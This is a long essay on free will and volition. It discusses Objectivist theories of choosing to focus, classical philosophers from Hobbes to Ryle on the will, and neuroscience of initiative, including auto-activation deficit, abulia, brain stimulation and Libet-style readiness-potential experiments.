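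So the argument depends on whether a person must be able to rule out all hidden causes of error before they can know anything. Binswanger says that people who rationalize have chosen to, and can know that they did. But people also make honest mistakes, as Rand accepted, and someone who remembers adding up a bill twice may have done it only once. Even people with free will would know very little if they had to rule out such mistakes first. And if careful checking is enough for knowledge, it is hard to see why the checking can't have causes.

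Rand's view of the senses raises a similar problem. She thinks they work automatically, and Binswanger says that all knowledge begins with perception, so people get knowledge from at least one process they don't choose. Objectivists answer that perception can't be mistaken but reasoning can, so people have to monitor their reasoning. That explains why reasoning needs correcting, but it doesn't show that the correcting has to be undetermined.

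Bayer uses a version of the argument about giving advice against critics of free will. They want people to look at the evidence, and he thinks it makes no sense to say that people *ought* to look unless they can either look or not. A compatibilist would say that advice is one of the causes of what people do, and that it works on those who can respond to reasons. Bayer would not think this gives listeners a real alternative, since each could still have done only one thing.

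### Causation by things

Many people find undetermined choices unbelievable because of what Rand considered a mistake about causation, the belief that every event has an earlier event as its cause. She held that things cause actions, and that what a thing can do depends on what it is. In the letter to Hospers she gives her law of causality as "A thing cannot act in contradiction to its nature". Binswanger adds that people are by nature able to focus or not. On this view, when someone focuses, the person causes the action.

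He also argues that the usual view of causation does not help determinists. If a cause is supposed to make its effect necessary, David Hume's objection applies, because nobody has ever observed the necessity, only one event following another. If causation means just that one kind of event always follows another, determinists need to find something that always happens before people focus and at no other time. Nobody had found such a thing by 1965. Binswanger accepted that this discovery would count against him but was confident it would never be made. Bayer goes further and claims that no experiment could ever disprove free will, because scientists presuppose it whenever they weigh evidence. This claim depends on the argument about knowledge being sound.

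Hospers complained that Rand's law was true only because of how she defined "nature". She answered, "You bet your life it is!" But if the law is true by definition, we can't use it to determine whether human nature leaves two courses open. Binswanger largely concedes this, claiming only that the law is compatible with volition and that determinists have the burden of proving that people couldn't have such a nature.

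Binswanger creates a problem for his account of volition when he tries to give the law more content. He quotes at length from the logician H. W. B. Joseph, who argued that a thing could act differently only if it were different, and that the same thing under the same conditions must have the same effect. If Joseph is right, the same person in the same conditions must always do the same thing, but Binswanger's definition of volition requires that the person could either focus or not. Binswanger could answer that some things have a nature that allows either outcome, but he would then have to give up Joseph's principle for people and explain why it holds for everything else.

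### Whether a preference comes first

Few academic philosophers have joined the debate about focus, which has mostly stayed among people who know Objectivism well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), only a few professional philosophers have taken Rand's work seriously, and most of the serious writing on it has appeared in books or in journals without peer review. The encyclopedia attributes this partly to her polemical style and her failure to consider objections. The claim that determinism undermines itself has received more attention. Bayer traces it from Epicurus and Kant to a 1969 article by James Jordan in *The Review of Metaphysics* and a recent book by Robert Lockie, and he has published a related paper in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*.

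One of them is Roger Bissell, a professional musician who also writes on philosophy. In *The Journal of Ayn Rand Studies* (volume 15, 2015), he argues that the standard Objectivist theory amounts to "Agency-Indeterminism" and proposes replacing it with "value-determinism" combined with "conditional free will". He restates the central objection in volume 17 (2017). The choice to focus, he says, rests on a preference for being oriented toward reality, which comes before every deliberate decision to focus. On his view, whichever preference is strongest at the time causes the choice. The person holding the letter drags their attention back from the bill because at that moment they care more about knowing than about being comfortable. Merlin Jetton, a retired actuary, agreed with much of Bissell's criticism but thought he had reformed the theory only slightly and neglected the role of thinking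 in volition.

Binswanger's thesis contains a possible reply. He argues that desires and beliefs exist only because a person has already perceived and identified things, so "nothing in consciousness could compel consciousness". This might be true of a small child's first thought, but an adult sitting on the edge of the bed has had preferences for decades, and it isn't clear why they should have no influence until the adult is fully awake. Binswanger also says that anyone who asks *why* a person focused has already given up on free will, and the topics of his later lecture course (1999) include "the error in asking" what makes one man focus and another not. The question has no answer if the theory is correct, but Bissell has offered one, and Binswanger already accepts a similar answer for every other choice, since he thinks people reach for the book or the gun according to what they most want.

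Bissell needs some way to tell which preference is strongest before the person has chosen. If the "strongest" preference is just the one the person acted on, no choice could count against his view. The intellectualists faced the same problem with a person's "last judgment".

### Choosing to focus while out of focus

In 1964 Branden addressed a reader's question in *The Objectivist Newsletter* about whether a person must already be thinking to choose to think. Binswanger answers that nobody can deliberate about whether to focus, because deliberating requires focus. Even people who are in focus and firmly decide to stay focused can let their minds drift until they are no longer aware of having decided anything. They may then feel a vague uneasiness, which they can examine or ignore.

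It is hard to see how someone in that state chooses anything, since they can't compare the options and may not realize there are any. The best answer is that focus comes in degrees. Nobody chooses to wake from a coma, but a person who is half awake, or who feels uneasy when they see the corner of an envelope under a magazine, is aware enough to look a little harder, and then harder again. This explains how the choice is possible, but the choice still isn't based on reasoning. People who pull themselves together on the edge of the bed haven't first worked out that doing so would be best, and in that respect the choice is like picking one of two identical cans.

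Blame is also a difficulty for Rand's theory. Evaders know roughly what they are avoiding, so she can reasonably hold them responsible. The further people drift, the less they know about what they are missing, so it is easier to blame them for starting to drift than for not stopping. Binswanger considers whether this traces responsibility back to childhood. He thinks people build their characters through their choices to think or not, so a two-year-old's choices might seem to settle the rest of their life. He replies, on what he admits is shaky evidence, that a child's mind may not set until the age of five or six, or even puberty. Even after that, he thinks, character only inclines people toward thinking or away from it. Someone who has avoided thinking for years will find it harder to start, but Binswanger doubts that anyone ever loses the choice completely.

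## The case against a separate will, and the replies

Rand denied that the will is a separate faculty but thought people originate the choice to focus, whereas Bissell traced that choice to the strongest preference. Philosophers had a similar argument in the seventeenth century. Thomas Hobbes thought that choosing is only the last desire in a series, and Baruch Spinoza thought that the will is nothing more than our ideas. Three centuries later, Gilbert Ryle argued that acts of will could not serve the purpose for which philosophers had invented them.

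### Hobbes and the last appetite

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes deliberation as a series of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, about one possible act. The person holding the unopened medical letter wants to know the result, dreads it, hopes it is normal and dreads it again, until they have read the letter or think they can't. Hobbes calls the last appetite or aversion before the act or omission the will, by which he means "the act, not the faculty, of willing". Animals also go through such a series, so he concludes that they deliberate and have wills too.

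Hobbes explains judgment in the same way as the will. Someone trying to find out whether a thing is true has one opinion after another, and the last one is their judgment. On his account, neither deliberation nor inquiry needs a separate power to end it. *How by Deliberation From Passions*, a chapter of his earlier *Elements of Law*, had already defined the will as the last appetite or fear in deliberation. It adds that people who deliberate are taking away their own liberty, because they are free to do a thing or not only until they finish deliberating. *Leviathan* lists "free will" with "a round quadrangle" as an example of words that mean nothing, and Hobbes holds that being free is just having nothing in the way.

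The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in his 1788 essay *The Will*, replies that willing and desiring are different acts. People can desire almost anything, including their children's happiness, but they can will only an action of their own that they believe is in their power. They can also will what they don't desire. For example, a judge who pities a criminal and wants him to live may still condemn him to death.

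Hobbes could answer that the judge also has an appetite for doing his duty, and that this appetite came last. He would have more trouble with another of Reid's examples, a merchant who resolves to retire to the country once he has made a fortune of a certain size. The merchant may keep this resolution for thirty or forty years before he acts on it. For Hobbes, the will comes immediately before the act, so the merchant has no will to retire until the day he does it. Hobbes could call the resolution an inclination, but people have many inclinations that they never settle on. The example is good evidence that settling on a plan is a distinct function, which counts against the view that "the will" is only a name for the desire a person acts on. It doesn't show that the merchant's decision had no earlier cause.

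Reid thinks people originate their choices, and he compares reasons to advice. A person can be pushed across a room or given arguments for walking across it. Reid says that only someone who walks because of the arguments has moved entirely by their own act. He thinks passion works more like the push, and he accepts something close to Hobbes's account of a hungry dog that leaves meat alone because it fears a beating, and of a soldier who advances because he will certainly die if he retreats. But he thinks a person who calmly weighs distant goods is doing something else. Hobbes could agree that arguments and pushes are different kinds of cause, since arguments work by changing what people expect, and so what they want. Reid's comparison doesn't show that someone who has heard the arguments could still go either way.

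### Spinoza on will and intellect

Spinoza's objection to Descartes, that having an idea already means affirming it, is part of a broader attack on mental faculties. In Part II of the *Ethics*, he argues that a cause determines each volition, another cause determines that cause, and so on to infinity, so the mind has no absolute power to will or not to will. He adds that "the will" is at best a general term for what particular volitions have in common, related to them as "stone-ness" is to this or that stone.

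Spinoza argues that a volition is nothing more than an idea. By "will" he means the power to affirm or deny, not desire. His example in proposition 49 is affirming that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without the idea of a triangle, and he says the idea of a triangle must also involve this affirmation. Since neither can exist without the other, the affirmation is nothing apart from the idea. He says he picked the example at random, so the same must hold for every volition, and he concludes that will and intellect "are one and the same".

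Spinoza's triangle example is unusually favorable to him. The idea of a triangle may involve facts about its angles, but the idea that a test result is normal doesn't involve its own truth, and the person holding the letter seems able to consider it without accepting it. Spinoza replies that people who suspend judgment are only perceiving that they don't know enough. He points out that this happens even when we dream that we are dreaming, though nobody thinks dreamers can suspend judgment at will. This account is plausible for many cases of doubt. It makes suspending judgment something people find themselves doing, whereas Locke thought people could suspend a desire on purpose.

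Spinoza's argument from the triangle, if sound, shows that Descartes was wrong to make believing an act of a separate will. But the argument is about belief, so someone can accept it and still think that deciding to open a letter is more than concluding that opening it is best. The argument from causes does apply to action, but it rules out a power that originates acts only if every volition has a determining cause, which Scotus and Reid deny. The comparison with stone-ness shows that a general word need not name an extra thing, but the word may still name an ability. "Sight", for example, is a general word for what all acts of seeing have in common, and it also names an ability that people can lose.

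Spinoza also considers the donkey between two piles of hay. He accepts that a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, stood at equal distances from food and drink, and perceived nothing else would die. When asked whether such a person would be an ass rather than a human being, he says he doesn't know. The person's death seems absurd only if we forget how little they perceive. A patient choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday for a scan can see which date comes first on the form, and Spinoza could say that seeing this is enough to make them pick it.

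### Locke on faculties as agents

In the chapter "Of Power" in his *Essay*, Locke accepts calling the understanding and the will faculties if that only means that people can understand and choose. But he complains that philosophers treat these abilities as "distinct agents in us", which have their own territories and give and obey orders. He says we might as well explain singing by a singing faculty that sings. If someone explains the letter in the drawer by saying that the will overruled the intellect, we still have to ask why the will did that, which is the original question asked about a small person inside the person with the letter.

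Locke's complaint about treating faculties as agents easily applies to Henry of Ghent, who described the will as a master and reason as a servant with a lamp. But as Hoffmann pointed out, the medieval theologians agreed that, strictly speaking, it is the person who acts. A defender of an originating power can therefore accept Locke's point and say that the *person* begins the act. The complaint also doesn't count against treating the will as a distinct function, because Locke himself thinks willing is a different ability from understanding.

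### Ryle's dilemma

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacks the theory that a mental act called a volition causes each voluntary movement. He thinks this theory is part of a mistaken picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", a non-physical thing that controls the body from inside.

Ryle points out that nobody talks about volitions except to support the theory. People don't report that they performed five quick and easy volitions between midday and lunch, and believers in volitions can't say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. We also don't look for volitions when deciding whether someone is at fault. If a boy ties a granny knot instead of a reef knot, we ask whether he had learned to tie reef knots, whether he usually gets them right, and whether his fingers were numb. We can answer all of this without knowing what went on in his mind just before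 he tied it.

Reid's earlier account of volition helps answer the nursery rhyme example. He thought that a drummer plays each beat from habit, without willing it separately, and that an act of will can last for hours, as when someone follows a long proof. So a person might recite the whole rhyme with one volition. Reid also thought that volition is too simple to define and that people know what it is by attending to it in themselves, though he admitted that they usually overlook the small efforts in easy actions. Ryle would ask why anyone should believe in efforts that people overlook. Even if Reid is right about what we notice, noticing an effort doesn't tell us what caused it.

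Ryle's best-known argument is a dilemma:

1. According to the theory, an act is voluntary because a volition caused it.
2. This has to apply to mental acts as well as movements, since people can also concentrate on algebra or imagine something wicked voluntarily.
3. A volition is a mental act, so we can ask whether the volition to pull a trigger is itself voluntary.
4. If it isn't, the person can't help willing to pull the trigger, and it is absurd to call pulling it voluntary.
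5. If it is, then an earlier volition must have caused it, a still earlier volition must have caused that one, and so on forever.
6. So volitions can't be what makes acts voluntary.

Some philosophers tried to avoid an infinite regress of volitions by saying that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Ryle replied that volitions would presumably be neither virtuous nor wicked either, which would be a problem for moralists who trace all virtue and wickedness to the will. He also thought that replacing volitions with ordinary choices would not help. If a choice has to be voluntary, and a prior choice makes it so, then that prior choice needs another one before it, and so on without end.

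The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who explains people's control over their acts by a prior act of will. It doesn't refute the claim that volition is a distinct function that a person could lose. Someone can make that claim without accepting step 1, because it is about what gets people started, not what makes their acts voluntary. A car's starter motor gets the engine going without needing another starter motor itself. Ryle insisted that his argument preserved the difference between strong-willed and weak-willed people. He described strength of will as a tendency to stick to tasks without being discouraged or distracted. He denied that this tendency consists in performing a special kind of inner act, but people could still have more or less of it, or lose it through an injury.

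### Willing as active in itself

Another way to answer Ryle is to reject his assumption that a volition can be voluntary only if another volition causes it. Salt makes soup salty without needing more salt to make itself salty. Similarly, a volition might make a movement voluntary without needing another volition, because a volition is by nature something the person does.

Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann have developed this idea most fully, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. Ginet thinks every basic action has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the person as if they are directly making it happen. He doesn't think they literally cause it, and he holds that nothing needs to. McCann says a basic action is a spontaneous undertaking, and that meaning to do it is part of the action itself, not an effect of something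 earlier.

Ginet admits that a scientist could produce the actish quality by stimulating someone's brain, even if the person had no desire or intention to act. It would seem to them that they were acting, but it is hard to believe that they would be. According to the encyclopedia, the same could happen with an event that the person means to be their own act, so McCann has to rely on spontaneity, which he says nothing simpler can explain. He may be right that explanation has to stop somewhere. But people could at least recognize Ginet's quality, even if a scientist could fake it, while McCann gives us no way to recognize spontaneity except by already knowing that the person is really acting. Henry of Ghent's "power for moving" had a similar fault.

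Both philosophers also have to explain how people act for reasons if reasons don't cause their acts. In an example adapted from Ginet, a woman goes into a room where a friend is asleep. She wants the glasses she left there, and she would also like to wake him for company, though she knows he needs the sleep. Ginet says she goes in for her glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends her entering to satisfy that desire, and has no such intention about waking him. But suppose her desire for company made her go in, and her desire for the glasses had no influence. Most people would then say the glasses were her excuse rather than her reason, but Ginet's conditions don't distinguish the two.

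These accounts show that Ryle's regress can be avoided. Whether they support a power that originates acts depends on whether anyone can control an act that has no cause.

### Luck and the replayed choice

Suppose someone decides to steal but could have decided not to, right up to the moment of decision. Then there is a possible world with exactly the same history, including the same thoughts, desires and efforts, in which they decide against it. Nothing about the person beforehand explains why they decided one way rather than the other. Critics conclude that the difference is luck, for which people aren't responsible.

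In a paper published in 2000, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrates the problem by imagining that God replays a choice. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines what she will do. After she chooses, God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again. In the figures that peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice has at one stage told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. Later the totals are 493 and 508. Anyone watching would come to think that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But the original choice was no different from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too. Van Inwagen still thinks that people plainly have free will, but that how they can have it is a mystery.

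Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects that van Inwagen has no right to assume that the proportion of Alice's lies would settle toward a fixed value over many replays. He relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if Alice has the same definite probability of lying in every replay. But he is trying to establish whether she has any such probability. For all he has shown, she might lie once, then tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 9% and about 91% and never settle.

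Buchak is right about the mathematics, and someone who thinks a free act can't have a fixed chance beforehand can use her reply. But the thief example doesn't involve probabilities. Even if Alice's lies followed no pattern, she would lie in one replay and not in the next, though she and her reasons were the same, and nothing would explain the difference. The challenge is to say how her choice differs from the output of a device that nobody would call free. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians, who think people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, can't plausibly do this.

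Robert Kane replies that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. If a man hits a glass tabletop and it is undetermined whether it will break, he may still be responsible when it does, because he was trying to break it. Kane thinks people in a moral conflict try to make both choices at once, so whichever they make, they succeed at something they were trying to do. But it is strange to suppose that a thief was trying both to decide to steal and to decide not to. And we hold the man responsible for the tabletop partly because we assume he hit it freely, so Kane still has to explain what makes the thief's efforts free.

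Alfred Mele points out that people influence how likely they are to act in certain ways. An adult may be likely to steal because of things they did earlier, and they can be partly responsible for that likelihood. This influence has to start with a child's decisions, but Mele thinks a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit even if he might have snatched it. A little credit is easier to accept than full responsibility for a single undetermined choice, but this reduces the problem without removing it.

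The luck objection applies only to a power to choose either way given exactly the same history, so it is no problem for a separate will that works deterministically, or for the view that willing is just reasoning that ends in action.

### Agent causation

Reid thought that when people act freely, they cause their choices themselves. This view is called agent causation, and its modern defenders include Roderick Chisholm, Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke. They say that a person, a lasting thing rather than an event, can cause a decision, and that this is more than the person's beliefs and desires causing it. Since a person isn't the kind of thing that can be an effect, the person is an uncaused cause of the decision. Binswanger reached a similar position from Rand's claim that things cause actions.

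Van Inwagen thinks agent causation doesn't make choices any less random. Speaks (2009) explains the argument in the lecture notes *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*. Suppose Alice causes one of two brain events, LIE or TRUTH, which determines whether she lies or tells the truth. God replays the choice thousands of times. Alice sometimes causes LIE and sometimes TRUTH, and nothing settles before replay 5,087 which she will cause. It therefore seems random which event occurs in that replay, and also random which occurred the first time.

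A defender can answer that "random" is ambiguous. Nothing before the choice explains why LIE occurred rather than TRUTH, but that doesn't mean nobody controlled LIE, if Alice caused it. This is a fair reply, because an act can be unpredictable and still be controlled. The defender still has to say what it means for Alice to cause LIE, beyond LIE's occurring in her brain with no earlier cause that settled it. If they answer that it can't be analyzed further, they are in much the same position as McCann.

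Agent causation also makes it hard to say how reasons explain what people do. O'Connor thinks a desire can explain a decision, even if the desire causes nothing, as long as the person already had it and then causes in themselves an intention to act in order to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that explanations don't usually work like this. If lightning starts a brush fire after a drought, the dryness of the brush explains why the lightning caused a fire, because the dryness helped cause it. We wouldn't accept the explanation just because the fire had some feature that matched the dryness.

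Clarke avoids this by letting reasons be causes too. In an example of his kind of view, Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. He has reasons for both, and each set of reasons has some chance of causing the matching decision, but only if Leo also causes it. He tells the truth, and his reasons for honesty help to explain why. This improves on O'Connor's account, but if God replayed the choice, Leo would sometimes act on his reasons for lying, and nothing would explain why he caused that decision instead.

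Derk Pereboom argues that people could have free will only if they were agent causes, and that the evidence suggests they are not. If he is right, nobody has the originating power that Scotus and Reid described.

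## Evidence from the brain: when people can judge but do not act

Pereboom doubts that anyone has the power to originate a choice, but people who agree with him can still think that willing is a function distinct from reasoning. One way to test whether it is distinct is to look for people whose brain damage has left them able to judge what would be best but unable to start doing it.

### Patients who wait for a prompt

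In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help people select and start actions. The patients weren't paralyzed, but they sat or lay for hours doing nothing. One had an unlit cigarette in his mouth, and when someone asked what he was doing, he said he was waiting for a light. When someone gave the patients a task, they did it, often well, and then stopped again.

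Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a case report, patients hardly move or speak spontaneously, show little emotion and report "mental emptiness". Prompting helps only for a while, and long-term studies have found no significant recovery of initiative. Many patients also have trouble with planning and mental control, but some have no cognitive problems.

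One man never asked for food, even after more than a day without it. Whenever his doctors asked what he was thinking about, he said he had no thoughts. He was alert and performed normally on most tests but had moderate difficulty with those that depend on the frontal lobes.

Such patients have stopped thinking on their own as well as acting on their own, so it is too simple to say that they can judge but can't act. Left alone with an unopened medical letter, the man might never have wondered what was in it. If a nurse had asked whether he should read it now, the question might have prompted him to give a sensible answer and then open it. He had trouble starting to think or act, but once someone else started him, the steps in between mostly worked. Rand's picture of the mind as a machine without a spark plug fits these patients rather well, except that another person can start them.

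Other patients are more like the letter-holder. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, or lack of drive, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but can't get themselves to start. Some clinicians call the symptom avolition, and people who have it can often act when someone tells them to. If willing were only reasoning that ends in action, it would be hard to say what these people lack, since their reasoning seems complete. But this is a clinical description, and people who talk about a plan may care about it less than they once did.

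### Squeezing for money

In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Schmidt and colleagues tested whether patients with auto-activation deficit fail to turn an expected reward into effort. They compared 13 of these patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and roughly indicates how strongly they react to something.

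When following instructions, the patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their grip as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin reacted about as much to the money. But they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones.

This result is better evidence for a separate function than the patients' idleness is. An instruction and a sum of money both give people a reason to squeeze. The patients had the strength and understanding to act on the instruction, and their sweating suggests that the money meant something to them. But sweating only shows arousal, and a person can get excited about a large sum without judging that it is worth a harder squeeze.

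Other researchers have found signs that evaluation changes too. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, asked people to decide whether a reward was worth a certain effort. Their patients had damage to the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, and to a related area. The size of the reward influenced these patients less than usual, but they were as sensitive to effort as healthy people. They seem to have weighed the options differently, not just failed to act on their decisions.

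Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied one profoundly apathetic patient with damage to the globus pallidus. In two eye-movement tasks, rewards had too little effect on what the patient did, and treatment that acts on the dopamine system reversed this. If a drug can restore part of a person's initiative, at least that part has ordinary physical causes.

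People may act apathetically because they don't value what is available, or because they value it but can't turn that into action. Their behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes a room that researchers stocked with each participant's favorite food, drinks, magazines and music. People with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes still explored it very little, and either explanation could account for this. Some animal evidence supports the second. In *Chemogenetic Disconnection between the Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Rostromedial Caudate Nucleus*, Oyama, Hori and colleagues (2022) temporarily cut communication between a brain area that processes the value of rewards and the part of the basal ganglia it sends signals to. This disrupted two macaque monkeys' ability to use rewards to guide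 their actions.

Damage to these circuits therefore probably affects both how much people value a reward and how readily they act on that value, and the relative size of the two effects may differ between patients. Schmidt's experiment is the most useful here because it measured a reaction to the reward separately from the effort.

### Abulia, akinetic mutism and a disputed map

Abulia is a marked loss of initiative. In its most severe form, akinetic mutism, patients are awake but hardly move or speak. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who lost almost all spontaneous speech and movement after a stroke in the inner part of her left frontal lobe. After she recovered, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had nothing to say, and that her mind had been empty. Like Laplane's patients, she had thought of hardly anything to do, and she doesn't seem to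 have been struggling to carry out decisions.

Damage in quite different places can cause these conditions. Darby, Joutsa and colleagues, in *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (2018), collected 28 published cases of abulia or akinetic mutism after a stroke. The damage was in the globus pallidus in 29% of cases, the thalamus in 25%, the anterior cingulate cortex in 21%, and elsewhere in the rest. (The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.) To find out what these places have in common, the researchers used a method called lesion network mapping:

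1. They traced the damage in each published scan onto a standard brain.
2. They took scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest and looked for regions whose activity rose and fell together with activity at the damaged spot.
3. They laid the 28 resulting maps over one another to see where they overlapped.

All 28 damaged spots had connections of this kind to the anterior cingulate. The researchers then looked at 25 people whose strokes had paralyzed one side of the body. These people can't start some movements either, but they still want to. Their brain damage had weaker links to the anterior cingulate.

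In 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues challenged the method in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, they found that it produces nearly the same map for any condition, which would affect more than 200 published studies. Every such study uses a standard map of connections in healthy brains, and The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports a mathematical analysis suggesting that the results all tend toward one pattern. The same article quotes Siddiqi, a defender of the method who once had similar worries but became convinced that the results were real and has since co-authored more than 30 papers using it.

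If the critics are right, finding all 28 cases within one network means little. The comparison with paralyzed patients is harder to dismiss, since a pattern that turns up for every condition should appear in both groups and cancel out. But even a perfect map wouldn't show which step had failed. Darby and colleagues acknowledge that their patients might have lacked the motivation to move, the ability to select a movement, or the ability to start one. They also relied on other doctors' case reports, so they couldn't test how well the patients judged what was best.

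*Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) links damage to the anterior cingulate with a disrupted electrical signal that accompanies reaching a goal. This suggests that the area helps people pursue goals, although noticing that one has finished a task is different from deciding to begin it.

### EVR: good reasoning and ruined decisions

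In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumor along with much of the lower and inner part of both his frontal lobes. His intelligence scores remained well above average, but he lost his money in a business venture that others had warned him against, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and atmosphere, and driving to each one to see how busy it was.

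Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave EVR descriptions of social problems. EVR could think of plenty of solutions and predict their consequences as well as healthy people could. After one session he said that he still wouldn't know what to do.

EVR seems almost the opposite of Laplane's patients, who did little thinking until someone asked them to. He kept thinking without settling on an option. His remark suggests that he hadn't judged which option was best, so his case may not show that settling is a separate function that he had lost. Damasio proposes that feelings normally mark some options as promising and others as dangerous, and that without those feelings EVR's options all seemed much alike. If so, he could describe considerations but couldn't weigh them properly, and his evaluation was incomplete.

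EVR shows that reasoning well about options on paper isn't enough for choosing well among them, though he was only one patient, and the tests involved other people's imaginary problems instead of his own. He isn't a clear case of a person who judges one thing best and can't choose it. His bad business decisions don't fit that description either, since he went ahead with them.

### Stimulating the will to persevere

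Besides studying what people lose through brain damage, researchers can sometimes study what electrical stimulation adds. Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons may place electrodes in the brain and pass small currents through them to find where seizures begin. In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford did this with two men who had electrodes in the anterior midcingulate cortex, just behind the front part of the cingulate.

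In *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*, Yong (2013) recounts that the first man's heart sped up and his chest tightened. He felt as if he were driving toward a storm and had to find a way through it. He described the feeling as more positive than negative, an urge to push harder. The second man felt that something bad was about to happen and that he would have to fight through it. Both had these feelings each time they received current there, and never when the doctors only pretended to switch it on. Current applied five millimeters away didn't produce them.

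The researchers recorded what the men felt, which Parvizi called "the will to persevere", but not whether they persevered at anything. The current may also have given the men a sense of danger, and determination is a natural response to danger. In that case, the current produced something like a reason to make an effort, and the effort followed in the usual way. William Seeley, a neurologist who wasn't involved in the study, said in Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013) that the area belongs to a network that detects important challenges and responds to them, which fits this interpretation.

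Parvizi's laboratory has collected many more cases. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) report on 660 sites in the cingulate and a neighboring area in 63 people, including some from earlier studies. Current at about 16% of the sites produced a sensation or movement in a particular part of the body. About 13% produced more complex experiences, such as floating in space, and the researchers put the will to persevere in this group. Sites only millimeters apart could have very different effects. These results weigh against the idea that Parvizi had found a center for willpower, since the will to persevere is one of many odd bodily states that people report when current reaches this part of the brain.

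Other stimulation studies show that people can feel they are willing an action without performing it, and can move without that feeling. Vassallo, Poole and colleagues (2025), in *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation*, describe a woman who fell silent during stimulation while she was counting aloud. She had lost control of her mouth, but it seemed to her that she was still counting. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven people during surgery. Current in the parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, made patients want to move, and stronger current made some believe they had moved when their muscles hadn't. Current in a region farther forward made them move without noticing. As James suspected, this is a problem for anyone who treats the feeling of willing an act as evidence of what caused it.

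### Libet's clock

The best-known experiments on volition involve healthy people deciding when to move. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked a handful of students to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move around a clock face. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. It is too faint to see reliably before a single movement, so researchers average many recordings, lining them up by the moment the person moved.

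On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had begun the action roughly 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to act. He thought people could still stop the movement in the remaining time, so he didn't conclude that they have no free will.

Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, tested a similar kind of stopping. They let 13 people choose between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly, and found that brain activity before the cue predicted the choice. Deciding to stop seems to have earlier causes in the brain, just as deciding to move does. This is a problem for Libet if he needed the veto to have no such causes, but a compatibilist would expect it.

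It is also doubtful that Libet's students made their decision when the signal began. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, much as Bayer did, that they had consciously decided to move before then and only the exact moment was still open.

### Readiness potential or noise?

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that the early part of the readiness potential may not be preparation at all. In their model, some activity in the brain, *x*, changes a little at each moment:

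change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

*I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point. *k* is a leak that pulls *x* down more strongly as *x* rises, and Δ*t* is a short interval of time. Without noise, *x* would rise to *I*/*k* and stay there. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold slightly above that level, so a random fluctuation has to carry it across, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

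Researchers can find a readiness potential even if the brain isn't preparing anything, because they line up their recordings by the moment of movement before averaging them. An analyst would make the same kind of selection by picking out the moments when a randomly wandering share price reached 100 and averaging the hour before each. The average would climb steadily toward 100, because the analyst chose only moments when the price had just got there.

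Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters using only how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same parameters, the model closely matched the average shape of the readiness potential in 14 people. They also tested a new prediction that, if activity is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest to an unexpected cue when activity is already near the threshold. While people were waiting to move, the researchers sometimes played a click that meant "move now". Before the fastest responses, the signal had been drifting in the direction of a readiness potential since well before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click, because they didn't expect it.

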